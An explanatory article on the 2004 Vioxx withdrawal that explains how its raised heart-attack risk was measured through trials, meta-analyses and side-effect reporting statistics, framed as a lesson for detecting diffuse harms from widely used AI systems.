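# The Vioxx withdrawal, drug-safety surveillance and the detection of diffuse AI harms

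## The Vioxx case and why its harm was hard to see

Vioxx was the brand name of rofecoxib, a prescription painkiller for arthritis and acute pain that the American company Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. It raised the risk of heart attack and stroke in some of the people who took it, and Merck withdrew it worldwide on September 30, 2004. The case is a standard reference in pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of evidence about a medicine's harms, especially after it goes on sale. Vioxx did diffuse harm, meaning harm spread thinly over many people that can be seen in a raised rate but not in any single case. A widely used AI system could do the same kind of harm, for instance by making some ordinary misfortune slightly more common among its users. Drug-safety researchers have spent decades building methods for finding such harms.

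### Five years on the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx on May 21, 1999. In March 2000 Merck released the results of VIGOR, a trial in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, in which heart attacks were about five times as common on Vioxx as on an older painkiller, naproxen. An FDA advisory committee met to discuss the heart risk in February 2001. On April 11, 2002, the agency had Merck add precautions about the risk to the drug's label, and sales continued for another two and a half years. By the time Vioxx was withdrawn, more than 80 million patients had taken it, according to the cardiologist Eric Topol. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) called the withdrawal the largest of any prescription drug in history. Merck (2004) put worldwide sales in 2003, the drug's last full year on the market, at $2.5 billion.

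Merck withdrew Vioxx because of a randomized, placebo-controlled trial called APPROVe, which was testing whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial because patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than patients on placebo, and the FDA gave the same reason in its announcement on the day of the withdrawal. Some accounts instead credit doctors' reports of side effects or a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), but neither led to the withdrawal. The best-known meta-analysis came out in November 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn.

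The decisive numbers on Vioxx's heart risk came by accident from a study of polyps, because nobody had run a trial whose main purpose was to measure that risk. But the study did set out to track heart attacks and strokes. Its own report, *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005), describes the tracking as part of a planned assessment of the drug's safety. Topol was therefore putting it a little too strongly when he wrote that the harm came to light "by happenstance", as was an Australian editorial, *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004), which called the trial "an unexpected source".

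### What the drug was meant to do

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 is active in inflamed tissue and contributes to pain and swelling. COX-1 helps to protect the lining of the stomach, which is why the older drugs can cause ulcers and bleeding. A COX-2 inhibitor such as Vioxx blocks COX-2 and leaves COX-1 largely unaffected. Its makers hoped for the same pain relief with fewer ulcers, and patients in the VIGOR trial did have less stomach and bowel trouble on Vioxx than on naproxen.

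The two enzymes also affect blood clotting. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which makes platelets clump and blood vessels narrow. Vessel walls mainly use COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which has the opposite effects. Aspirin and the older painkillers suppress both substances. Vioxx suppressed prostacyclin but not thromboxane, which could make clots more likely. A clot in an artery of the heart or brain is the usual immediate cause of a heart attack or stroke.

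In 1999, the year Vioxx was approved, Garret FitzGerald and colleagues reported that it suppressed prostacyclin in healthy volunteers. The result contradicted the standard view that vessel walls made prostacyclin mainly through COX-1, as FitzGerald (2004) recalled in *Coxibs and Cardiovascular Disease* after the withdrawal. But the pharmacology also allowed the opposite prediction. Inflammation in the arteries contributes to heart attacks, so an anti-inflammatory drug might prevent some, and Langton and colleagues still listed that hypothesis in November 2004. Even with the trial results, Bresalier and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how the laboratory findings related to the heart attacks. The mechanism was a good reason to look for harm, but researchers could not use it to predict whether heart attacks would increase on balance, or by how much.

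### Measuring a raised rate

To find that out, someone had to count heart attacks among users and compare the count with a background rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in comparable people who were not exposed. In APPROVe, the background rate came from the placebo group, where 26 patients had a heart attack, a stroke or a related clotting event over 3,327 patient-years, or 0.78 per 100 patient-years (one patient-year is one person followed for one year). In the Vioxx group, 46 patients had such an event over 3,059 patient-years, or 1.50 per 100. The relative risk, which is the second rate divided by the first, was 1.92. Its 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 1.19 to 3.11, so the data were consistent with anything from about a fifth more events to about three times as many.

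Calculating a rate of harm for a product on sale requires a measure of exposure as the denominator, meaning who used the product, which version, how much and for how long. Exposure in the trial was known almost exactly, at one 25-milligram tablet a day for an average of 2.4 years. The figures for use outside the trial were poor. The total of 80 million users counts someone who took Vioxx for a few days after an injury the same as an arthritis patient who took it daily for four years. After the withdrawal, Merck officials said they did not know how many users had taken the drug regularly, according to *Merck Recall of Arthritis Medication Vioxx Prompts New Questions on FDA Effectiveness*, California Healthline's summary of press coverage.

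Comparing users with non-users also introduces confounding, a misleading association produced by a third factor. Vioxx was promoted as easier on the stomach, so doctors had reason to prefer it for older and frailer patients, who have more heart attacks whatever they take. In one sample from the Californian health plan Kaiser Permanente, the average age was 72 for patients on Vioxx and 67 for those on ibuprofen. A crude comparison of the two groups would attribute some of the effect of that age difference to Vioxx. The APPROVe trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning patients to Vioxx or placebo, and the average age was 59 in both groups.

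Four years earlier, VIGOR had produced a signal, which is evidence strong enough to justify investigating whether a product causes a harm but too weak to prove it. The trial compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so a fivefold gap in heart attacks could mean that Vioxx caused them, that naproxen prevented them, that chance had exaggerated a smaller difference, or some mixture of these. If VIGOR counts as the first signal, the detection lag, the time from the drug's release to that signal, was about ten months. The label changed almost three years after release, and the withdrawal came five years and four months after release.

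Vioxx's harm would have been hard to detect before approval. In Merck's main pre-approval study, which lasted 12 months and included 3,900 patients, researchers saw a rise in blood pressure but no sign of heart attacks, according to KFF Health News' press summary, *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. About 4 percent of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious side effects that the trials before launch missed, according to a figure cited in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

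### What one doctor could see

If a family doctor had 20 patients on Vioxx for a year, the expected number of heart attacks, strokes or similar events among them would be 0.30 at the Vioxx group's rate, compared with 0.16 at the placebo group's rate. The doctor's chance of seeing at least one event would be about 26 percent, up from 14 percent without the drug. About three in four such doctors would therefore see no events. Most of the others would see only one, and would have little reason to connect it with the drug, because about half of the events on Vioxx would have happened anyway. Even if a doctor had kept 20 patients on Vioxx for its entire time on the market, the expected number of extra events would have been below one.

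When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, by contrast, a single event on live television was enough to show that something had failed.

The same difference becomes clear when enough records are combined. By a standard sample-size formula, a study needs roughly 3,500 patient-years on the drug, and as many off it, to have a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference between rates of 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years. It would take about 170 such practices to supply the patient-years on the drug in one year. APPROVe, with a little over 3,000 patient-years in each group, was only just big enough. If a million people took the drug for a year, the difference would amount to about 7,200 extra events.

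The harm from Vioxx was hard to detect because the drug caused heart attacks, which were already common. Steven Galson, then acting head of the FDA's drug evaluation center, said at the time of the withdrawal that the agency had watched the side-effect reports closely, but that so many Americans have heart attacks and strokes that it was difficult to attribute them to the drug, according to KFF Health News. David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist who had studied Vioxx and thought his own agency far too slow, was alarmed for the same reason. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, told a Senate committee that because millions of people had used the drug and the illness was common, even a small added risk would injure tens of thousands. Several of the other drugs whose withdrawal Graham had worked on caused acute liver failure or the destruction of red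 blood cells. Few people develop such conditions in any given year, so a handful of cases among users of a new drug is much easier to notice than a handful of heart attacks among elderly arthritis patients.

### How many people it harmed

No one can say which heart attacks Vioxx caused, so every estimate of the total is a rate of excess harm multiplied by an amount of use. The published estimates differ by a factor of more than forty, partly because they cover different populations.

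| Estimate of excess cases | Where, and what it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 28,000 | United States; heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths | Graham, from the records of Kaiser Permanente patients |
| 88,000 to 139,000 | United States; heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths | Graham, from the relative risks in VIGOR and APPROVe |
| 160,000 | Per 10 million users; heart attacks and strokes | Topol, from the excess in APPROVe |
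| 1.3 million | Worldwide; major cardiovascular events | Moslemzadeh and colleagues, from the excess in APPROVe |

Graham considered the first figure extremely conservative and preferred the second, which most later accounts round to 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. The figures differ mainly because they assume different relative risks. In the patient records, the standard dose raised the risk by about half compared with a rival drug, Celebrex. In APPROVe, it roughly doubled the risk compared with placebo, which implies twice as many extra cases. The range within the second figure comes from the background rate. Studies of people on similar painkillers had found 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, and the top of Graham's range exceeds the bottom by almost the same proportion.

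Graham added that 30 to 40 percent of these people had probably died, which would mean between 26,000 and 56,000 deaths. The evidence for this estimate is weaker. Ten patients died in each group of the APPROVe trial, so the trial doesn't directly support the death toll, although numbers this small could easily hide a real difference.

The two larger figures start from a different number in APPROVe. In the first results, 3.5 percent of the Vioxx group and 1.9 percent of the placebo group had a heart attack or stroke, an excess of 16 per 1,000 patients. Topol applied this rate to 10 million users in a chart of "potential risk", but in the text he wrote more cautiously of perhaps tens of thousands of victims. Moslemzadeh and colleagues give a potential worldwide total of 1.3 million, which is 16 per 1,000 multiplied by 80 million.

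That last step assumes that all 80 million people took Vioxx as the trial's participants did, daily and for more than two years on average, but actual use cannot have been that high. At APPROVe's excess rate of 0.72 events per 100 patient-years, 1.3 million extra events would require about 180 million patient-years of use. About two million people were taking the drug when Merck withdrew it, according to KFF Health News. Even if that many had taken it the whole time it was on sale, the total would be under 11 million patient-years, which at the same rate would mean around 77,000 extra events worldwide.

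This check underestimates the harm, because ordinary users were more prone to heart attacks than the trial's volunteers. Langton and colleagues made this point about patients with inflammatory arthritis, and thought the trial's excess might understate the harm for that reason. Some volunteers did have a history of cardiovascular disease, since the trial had excluded only people with recent or severe trouble. Bresalier and colleagues list such a history in 9 percent of the Vioxx group and 8 percent of the placebo group, although Topol took the volunteers to be free of the disease and Moslemzadeh and colleagues repeat this. Still, the placebo group had fewer than 3 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, a third or less of the background rates behind Graham's range. Multiplying 77,000 by three or four to allow for this gives a worldwide total of a few hundred thousand. The calculation is rough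 and relies on a press figure for the number of users, but the result fits Graham's estimate for the United States much better than 1.3 million does.

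## How clinical trials and meta-analyses established the heart risk

Each of these totals depends on a relative risk, and the best evidence for that risk came from Merck's own randomized trials. The relative risk was about five in VIGOR in 2000 and about two in APPROVe in 2004. Between those years, people analyzing largely the same trials found either serious harm or no harm, depending on what they compared Vioxx with and which events they counted.

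### VIGOR's two explanations

Merck ran the VIGOR trial to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients at 301 centers in 22 countries to take either 50 milligrams of Vioxx once a day or 500 milligrams of naproxen twice a day (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000, *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*). The Vioxx dose was twice the approved maximum for long-term use. Over a median of nine months, patients on Vioxx had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 for patients on naproxen.

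The article covered heart attacks in a few lines, giving percentages instead of counts (0.4 percent of patients on Vioxx, 0.1 percent on naproxen) and presenting the difference as a reduction on naproxen. Five years later, the journal's editors published the counts behind these percentages in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). There were 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, a ratio of 4.25. The article left out three more patients on Vioxx who had heart attacks, and the editors and the trial's authors later disagreed about the omission. Including those patients makes the count 20 against 4, a ratio of 5.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.68 to 20.13. The interval is so wide because few patients on naproxen had heart attacks, so two more in that group would have lowered the ratio to 3.3 and two fewer would have raised it to 10.

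VIGOR had no placebo group because people with rheumatoid arthritis could hardly go without daily treatment for most of a year. Let V be the relative risk of a heart attack on Vioxx compared with taking nothing, and N the same ratio for naproxen. VIGOR measured V divided by N and found about 5. That result is equally consistent with Vioxx being harmful and naproxen neutral (V = 5, N = 1), Vioxx being neutral and naproxen protective (V = 1, N = 0.2), or a mixture of the two (for example, V = 2, N = 0.4).

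### How strong naproxen's protection would have to be

If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented 80 percent of heart attacks to explain VIGOR's result. Some commentators estimated that this was about three times the effect of aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks. Even at the low end of VIGOR's confidence interval, naproxen would have had to prevent about 40 percent.

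Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) gave reasons for believing that naproxen had a large protective effect. In a laboratory comparison, naproxen at the VIGOR dose stopped platelets from clumping almost completely from one dose to the next, much as aspirin does. Ibuprofen did so only at its peak, and diclofenac, another older painkiller, reduced clumping by less than 40 percent. In a six-month trial of 464 patients who had just had a heart attack, flurbiprofen, a related drug that also acts strongly on platelets, cut heart attacks by 71 percent. The VIGOR investigators had also considered before their trial that patients on naproxen might have fewer clots, and Bombardier and colleagues said this was why independent committees reviewed such events.

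But nobody had run a large placebo-controlled trial of naproxen. The most direct evidence came from observational studies, most of them based on medical or insurance records. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) pooled 11 of these in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* and found a 14 percent lower risk of heart attack on naproxen (relative risk 0.86, confidence interval 0.75 to 0.99). Merck-funded studies tended to find more protection than the others. If N is 0.86, VIGOR's ratio of 5 implies that V is 4.3, and even the lower end of VIGOR's confidence interval implies a V of about 1.4.

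The pooled figure may understate naproxen's effect because prescription records don't show whether people took their tablets regularly. In VIGOR, 99 percent of patients took theirs on at least three-quarters of the days. Still, if the true reduction were 80 percent, irregular use would have to have removed most of the benefit to produce a pooled figure of 14 percent.

Study 090, a small six-week trial from the same period, did include a placebo group. It gave 390 arthritis patients a low dose of Vioxx, 196 a placebo and 392 another painkiller, nabumetone. Critics later pointed out that cardiovascular events were about three times as common on Vioxx as on placebo. Some of them describe the study as a warning from before approval, but Merck's background document lists it as a postmarketing study. The Vioxx group had only 45 patient-years of follow-up, in which less than one event would be expected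 at the rate later seen in APPROVe. A ratio based on so few events is weak evidence by itself, but the study mattered once researchers combined it with others.

### APPROVe's comparison with placebo

APPROVe could separate the two explanations because its patients did not need a painkiller. Doctors at 108 centers in 29 countries enrolled 2,586 people who had recently had a bowel polyp removed. They assigned 1,287 to Vioxx and 1,299 to placebo for a planned three years. Candidates first took placebo for six weeks, and only those who took at least 80 percent of their tablets entered the trial.

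When a doctor reported a possible clotting event, specialists checked it against a written definition without knowing which tablets the patient was taking. Doctors reported such events in 121 patients, and the specialists confirmed them in 72, of whom 46 were taking Vioxx and 26 placebo. The relative risk of 1.92 is based on these confirmed cases. Bresalier and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to heart attacks (21 on Vioxx, 9 on placebo) and strokes (11 and 6).

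For heart attacks alone, those counts give a V of about 2.5. Dividing that by an N of 0.86 predicts a ratio of about 3 in VIGOR, which is well inside VIGOR's interval. Harm from Vioxx and slight protection from naproxen can therefore account for both trials, with chance or VIGOR's doubled dose explaining the remaining gap between the predicted and observed ratios.

An external safety board periodically reviewed the results, using figures from a statistician who knew which treatment each patient was on. The trial had no formal stopping rule, such as a preset level of excess risk, so the board had to rely on judgment. One member, Marvin Konstam, was also lead author on a 2001 pooled analysis of Merck's trials that had found no excess risk over placebo. The board recommended stopping the trial about two months before its planned end, when it had collected nearly all of its data.

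### Whether the risk began only after 18 months

Merck said when it withdrew Vioxx that the added risk appeared only after 18 months of use. If so, anyone who had taken the drug for a shorter time had escaped it. The claim rests on a division of the APPROVe results that the investigators made after seeing them:

| Period | Events on Vioxx (per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
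|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |

Some evidence supports a delay before the heart risk appeared. A test the investigators had planned in advance indicated that the relative risk changed over time (p = 0.01). In Merck's trials of Vioxx against Alzheimer's disease, patients on the drug had fewer events than the placebo group in the first 18 months and more afterwards.

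But the table shows that the rate on Vioxx rose by less than a third between the two periods, while the rate on placebo fell by two-thirds. A placebo has no protective effect, so much of that fall was probably chance. If the placebo rate had stayed at its overall average of 0.78, the relative risk would have been about 1.7 in the early period and 2.2 in the later one. The interval for the early period also includes 1.92, so the data did not rule out a near-doubling of risk from the start.

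Other trials also point to an early risk. In VIGOR, the risks in the two groups began to diverge after about a month. Jüni and colleagues found a relative risk of 2.33 in trials shorter than six months and 2.17 in longer ones. In 2003, Merck had attributed the pattern in the Alzheimer's trials to chance because its pooled data showed no such trend.

The way APPROVe counted events may also have hidden some early harm. According to Health Imaging's *Lancet: Vioxx substantially increases risk of stroke, MI and death*, the investigators at first monitored patients only during treatment and for 14 days afterwards. More patients dropped out of the Vioxx group than the placebo group (32 percent against 25), and high blood pressure was among the most common side effects that led them to stop. Some of those at highest risk may therefore have left the trial before they had a heart attack.

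Baron and colleagues (2008), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, followed up participants after they had stopped treatment. Fifty-nine people in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group had had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal vascular event. According to HealthDay's *Stroke and Heart Attack Risk of Vioxx Confirmed*, the relative risk was broadly constant over time, and the researchers considered the data compatible with an early increase. The researchers had cardiovascular data for only 84 percent of participants, but the claim that Vioxx was safe for the first 18 months now looks weak.

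### How many events a trial needs

A trial's ability to detect a raised risk depends mainly on the number of events in it, and only indirectly on the number of patients. Suppose that two groups of equal size have D events between them. The natural logarithm of the measured relative risk (RR) then has a standard error of roughly 2/√D. For a result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, the logarithm must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80 percent of trials, which statisticians call 80 percent power, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Setting ln(RR) equal to 2.80 × 2/√D and solving for D gives:

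D ≈ 31.4 / (ln RR)²

A trial needs about 12 events to detect a relative risk of 5, and VIGOR had 24 heart attacks. Detecting a relative risk of 1.92 takes about 74 events, close to the 72 that APPROVe recorded. Detecting a relative risk of 1.2 takes about 940. At APPROVe's placebo rate, a trial would need about 110,000 patient-years to record that many events, which is 17 times APPROVe's total. A drug that raised the rate of heart attacks by a fifth could therefore injure many people without any trial of ordinary size detecting it.

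Healthy volunteers make the problem worse because they have few heart attacks. The typical rate in the control groups of the trials that Jüni and colleagues collected was 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. The rate was 11.6 among middle-aged and elderly people in Tennessee's Medicaid program, where more than 40 percent of Vioxx users had a history of cardiovascular disease. If Vioxx multiplied both rates by the same factor, a year of treatment would cause one extra heart attack per 556 patients like those in the trials and one per 70 patients like those in Tennessee.

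### Adding the trials together

Researchers can also get enough events by pooling trials. In a cumulative meta-analysis, they add trials in date order and recalculate the result after each one, which shows when the evidence first became strong enough to notice.

Jüni and colleagues searched journals, conference reports and FDA files and found 18 trials with 25,273 patients, all sponsored by Merck. They dated each trial by when Merck sent its safety data to the FDA, presented them at a major conference or published them, whichever came first. They calculated the relative risk of a heart attack in each trial and averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They added the trials in date order and recalculated the average each time.

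Before VIGOR, there were 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients and no sign of a difference between the Vioxx and control groups (p = 0.855). VIGOR brought the total to 40 heart attacks and lowered the p-value to 0.070. The next trial, study 090, added four more and lowered the p-value to 0.034, below the usual threshold of 0.05. By the end of 2000 there were 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30. The last data arrived in October 2001 and changed little. Jüni and colleagues concluded that the risk was evident from 2000 and that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

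Their average, however, combines trials that compared Vioxx with different treatments. The relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen, 1.55 against other painkillers and 1.04 against placebo, as expected if naproxen was protective and Vioxx harmless. Jüni and colleagues correctly replied that chance could easily produce differences of this size (p = 0.41), because the data were sparse. But the sparse data also meant that the placebo comparison, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12, could not show harm. The trials available in 2000 gave a strong signal, and the observational studies of naproxen made it unlikely that a protective effect of naproxen alone explained it. Langton and colleagues could still fairly write that there was no conclusive evidence from large enough randomized trials until APPROVe.

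Joseph Ross of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues (2009) avoided the naproxen problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. Lawsuits against Merck had given them access to individual patient data from 30 trials with 20,152 participants, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner*. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reported that six of the trials, with 36 percent of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, had never been published. Ross and colleagues counted clotting events and deaths from any cause, and recalculated the total as each trial finished. They found a worrying but uncertain excess in December 2000. By June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal, the excess was 35 percent (p = 0.05).

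The choice of outcome is open to question. In the Alzheimer's trials, Merck counted 36 deaths among patients on Vioxx and 19 among those on placebo, but most of the deaths were not heart-related, so some of the excess that Ross and colleagues found may have been unrelated to the heart. All six authors had worked as paid consultants for plaintiffs suing Merck. A Merck spokesman told MDedge that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions".

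### Merck's pooled analyses

Merck had been pooling its own trials since September 2000. Its first analysis covered more than 28,000 patients, and its last, with data up to June 2003, covered more than 32,000. Each time, the company found more cardiovascular events on Vioxx than on naproxen, but no discernible difference between Vioxx and placebo or other painkillers. According to HCPLive, Merck's chief executive told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the combined trials had shown no excess over placebo until APPROVe.

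| Data up to | Analysis | Vioxx compared with | Outcome | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | Merck, Alzheimer's trials | Placebo | Clotting events | 0.85 (0.53–1.35) |
| December 2000 | Jüni and colleagues | Placebo, naproxen and other painkillers | Heart attacks | 2.30 (1.22–4.33) |
| December 2000 | Ross and colleagues | Placebo | Clotting events or any death | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) |
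| June 2001 | Ross and colleagues | Placebo | Clotting events or any death | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) |
| April 2002 | Ross and colleagues | Placebo | Clotting events or any death | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) |
| June 2003 | Merck, Alzheimer's trials | Placebo | Clotting events | 1.01 (0.67–1.53) |
| September 2004 | Ross and colleagues | Placebo | Clotting events or any death | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) |

The two sides disagreed partly because they counted different outcomes. Merck's main outcome combined heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths. Jüni and colleagues argued that combining them dilutes an effect on heart attacks. Their own results support this, with a relative risk of 2.24 for heart attacks, 1.02 for strokes and 1.55 for a similar combined outcome. They also suspected that Merck had pooled patients from different trials without properly accounting for differences between them, and they criticized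 it for including events that no independent committee had checked.

Merck's negative results also ruled out less than the company suggested. Merck argued in its background document that the Alzheimer's trials were large enough to detect an excess as big as the one in VIGOR, where clotting events of all kinds were 2.38 times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen. That argument is correct, since detecting an excess of that size takes about 42 events by the formula above. But detecting a relative risk of 1.4, close to what Ross and colleagues found, would take nearly 280. The Alzheimer's trials were evidence against a doubling of risk in their patients, but they were compatible with an increase of up to about 50%.

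### False alarms from repeated testing

Repeatedly testing accumulating data, as cumulative meta-analyses and safety boards do, makes a false alarm more likely. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 percent with five evenly spaced tests and about 19 percent with ten. Statisticians compensate by requiring a smaller p-value at each test.

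Jüni and colleagues calculated their result 16 times. Under one common correction for repeated testing, each of the 16 tests would need a p-value below about 0.008. The first significant result, at 0.034, does not meet that threshold, and neither does the 0.010 at the end of 2000, but the 0.007 reached in 2001 does. The correction assumes that events arrive evenly, which they did not, but it suggests that a cautious analyst would have raised the alarm about a year later than Jüni and colleagues claimed. The p-values that Ross and colleagues reported for June 2001 and April 2002, 0.05 and 0.02, would not pass even a correction for five tests.

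Both teams also knew in advance which drug and which illness to examine. A regulator that tested 100 drugs for 20 illnesses at the 5 percent level would expect about 50 false findings of harm, even if it tested each drug-illness pair only once. This objection is weaker for Vioxx than for a drug picked at random, because its pharmacology had already suggested that it might cause clots. Merck had taken that possibility seriously enough in 1998 to set up expert review of such events in its future trials.

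The threshold for acting on a safety signal should depend on the action it triggers. Withdrawing a useful drug over a false alarm harms patients, while starting a trial to check the alarm mostly takes money and time. Merck did not complete a protocol for such a check until October 2002. It planned to combine APPROVe with two newer placebo-controlled trials, one in colon cancer and one in prostate cancer prevention, which together would have followed more than 25,000 people. The prostate trial did not begin until 2003, and the safety board for the combined study never met.

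## Why side-effect reports missed the signal

In a trial, investigators count every heart attack among the patients they follow. For everyone else who took Vioxx, regulators relied mainly on spontaneous reports, unsolicited reports from clinicians, patients or companies that a product may have caused harm. Dutch reviewers noticed heart problems in such reports within months of the drug's launch in the Netherlands. But in the best-known later study, heart attacks did not stand out in the World Health Organization's (WHO) international database until the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. That study probably exaggerates the delay, but the reports were slow under any interpretation of the evidence.

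### From a doctor's suspicion to an international database

A side-effect report begins when someone suspects the drug. If a patient on a painkiller has a heart attack and the doctor attributes it to age and blood pressure, nobody files a report. A doctor who suspects the painkiller can report it to the national regulator, through the Yellow Card scheme in Britain or the MedWatch form in the United States, or to the manufacturer.

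A company must send the FDA a report once it has an identifiable patient and reporter, a suspect product and an adverse reaction, according to two FDA officials in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022). The company also decides whether the reaction is serious and whether the label already mentions it, and tries to obtain missing details. The FDA receives nearly two million reports a year from companies and several hundred thousand directly from the public. It kept them for years in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), then moved the data to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, on March 11, 2026.

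Each report has a written account of the case and a set of coded fields. Analysts count the reaction codes, which come from MedDRA, a medical dictionary with about 10,000 standard terms. The raw data need a lot of cleaning first. At a workshop summarized in the Institute of Medicine's *Emerging Safety Science* (2008), the statistician William DuMouchel said that the FDA's database contained some 300,000 names for about 3,000 drug ingredients. Roughly a tenth of its three million reports were duplicates, partly because a patient taking three companies' drugs can lead to three reports of one event.

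National centers send their reports to VigiBase, the WHO database run by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. By 2010, VigiBase held more than nine million reports from over 100 countries.

Assessors at the company and the regulator also judge whether the drug probably caused the event. Ball and Dal Pan describe this as largely expert judgment, based on the event's timing and other possible explanations. An elderly arthritis patient's heart attack nearly always has another possible explanation.

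### Comparing shares of reports

Side-effect reports cannot give a rate of harm because they don't show how many people took the drug or for how long, and many events go unreported. At APPROVe's placebo rate, a million people would have about 2,700 heart attacks a year without any drug effect, so a count of 30 reports means little by itself.

Analysts get around this by asking whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports on a drug. They sort every report in the database into a two-by-two table:

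| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the reaction's share of reports on the drug by its share of reports on other drugs. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d)

When the reaction is a small share of all reports, the two are almost equal. Regulators in Britain and Australia treat a pair as a signal if its PRR is at least 2, it has at least three reports, and its chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the count departs from chance, is at least 4. These criteria come from *Comparing Time to Adverse Drug Reaction Signals in a Spontaneous Reporting Database* (Wahab, Pratt and colleagues, 2013).

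Suppose a drug has 2,000 reports in total and has caused five reported cases of torsades de pointes, an uncommon and dangerous heart rhythm disturbance. If torsades accounts for one in 10,000 reports on other drugs, the expected number among 2,000 is 0.2. Five reports give a PRR of 25.

Now suppose the drug has instead caused five reported heart attacks, and heart attacks account for one in 200 reports on other drugs. The expected number is 10, so the total is 15 and the PRR is 1.5. Doctors have reported as many injuries from the drug as before, but the ratio is below the threshold.

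One in 200 is a realistic figure. The Australian database that Wahab and colleagues studied had 435 reports on Vioxx by the end of 2002, and six of them, or 1.4 percent, were of heart attacks. The PRR was 2.70, which implies that heart attacks made up about 0.5 percent of the reports on other drugs.

The PRR also depends on what else doctors report. If Australian doctors had sent 200 more reports of rashes and stomach pain on Vioxx, the PRR for heart attacks would have fallen to about 1.9, below the threshold, without any change in the number of heart attacks. If the database already holds many heart attack reports for a different drug, they also lower the PRR by raising the expected share. This effect, known as masking, partly hides the new problem.

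### Shrinkage and the EB05 threshold

The PRR is unreliable when there are few reports. The FDA notes that the PRR does not adjust for small counts or for the number of comparisons, and regulators screen millions of drug–reaction pairs. If a million pairs each had an expected count of 0.00001 reports, about ten would have a single report by chance alone, and each of those would have 100,000 times as many reports as expected.

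Bayesian shrinkage deals with this by pulling a ratio toward the typical value for the whole database, more strongly when fewer reports support it. In DuMouchel's example, a single report has such a small expected count that the ratio is 3,000, and the model reduces it to 2 or 3. A ratio based on 10 to 20 reports usually falls only slightly, and one based on several hundred hardly changes.

A simple approximation of shrinkage adds one to both the observed count n and the expected count e, giving (n + 1) / (e + 1). Real programs estimate the size of the adjustment from the data, but this version behaves similarly. In Australia in 2000, a single report of heart failure on the new diabetes drug rosiglitazone produced a PRR of about 46. The approximation reduces it to about 2. Later trials confirmed that rosiglitazone does cause heart failure, so a regulator using shrinkage would have discounted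 a correct early hint along with a much larger number of coincidences.

EB05 is a cautious version of the shrunken ratio. Under the model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true reporting ratio is higher than EB05. If EB05 is 2, analysts can be fairly confident that reports of the reaction are at least twice as common as expected.

In the approximation, the uncertainty follows a gamma distribution with shape n + 1 and rate e + 1, and EB05 is its fifth percentile. The five torsades reports above have an EB05 of about 2.2, which is enough for a signal, but the 15 heart attack reports have an EB05 of 0.9. Heart attacks would reach the threshold only at 30 reports, which is 20 more than expected. The drug would therefore have to cause four times as many reported injuries to produce a signal.

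### When heart attacks stood out in VigiBase

In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what analysts could have seen in VigiBase in each quarter. They found that the first report of a heart attack on Vioxx appeared in the fourth quarter of 2003. EB05 first exceeded 2 a year later, at 2.94. In European health records, they found a signal from 2000.

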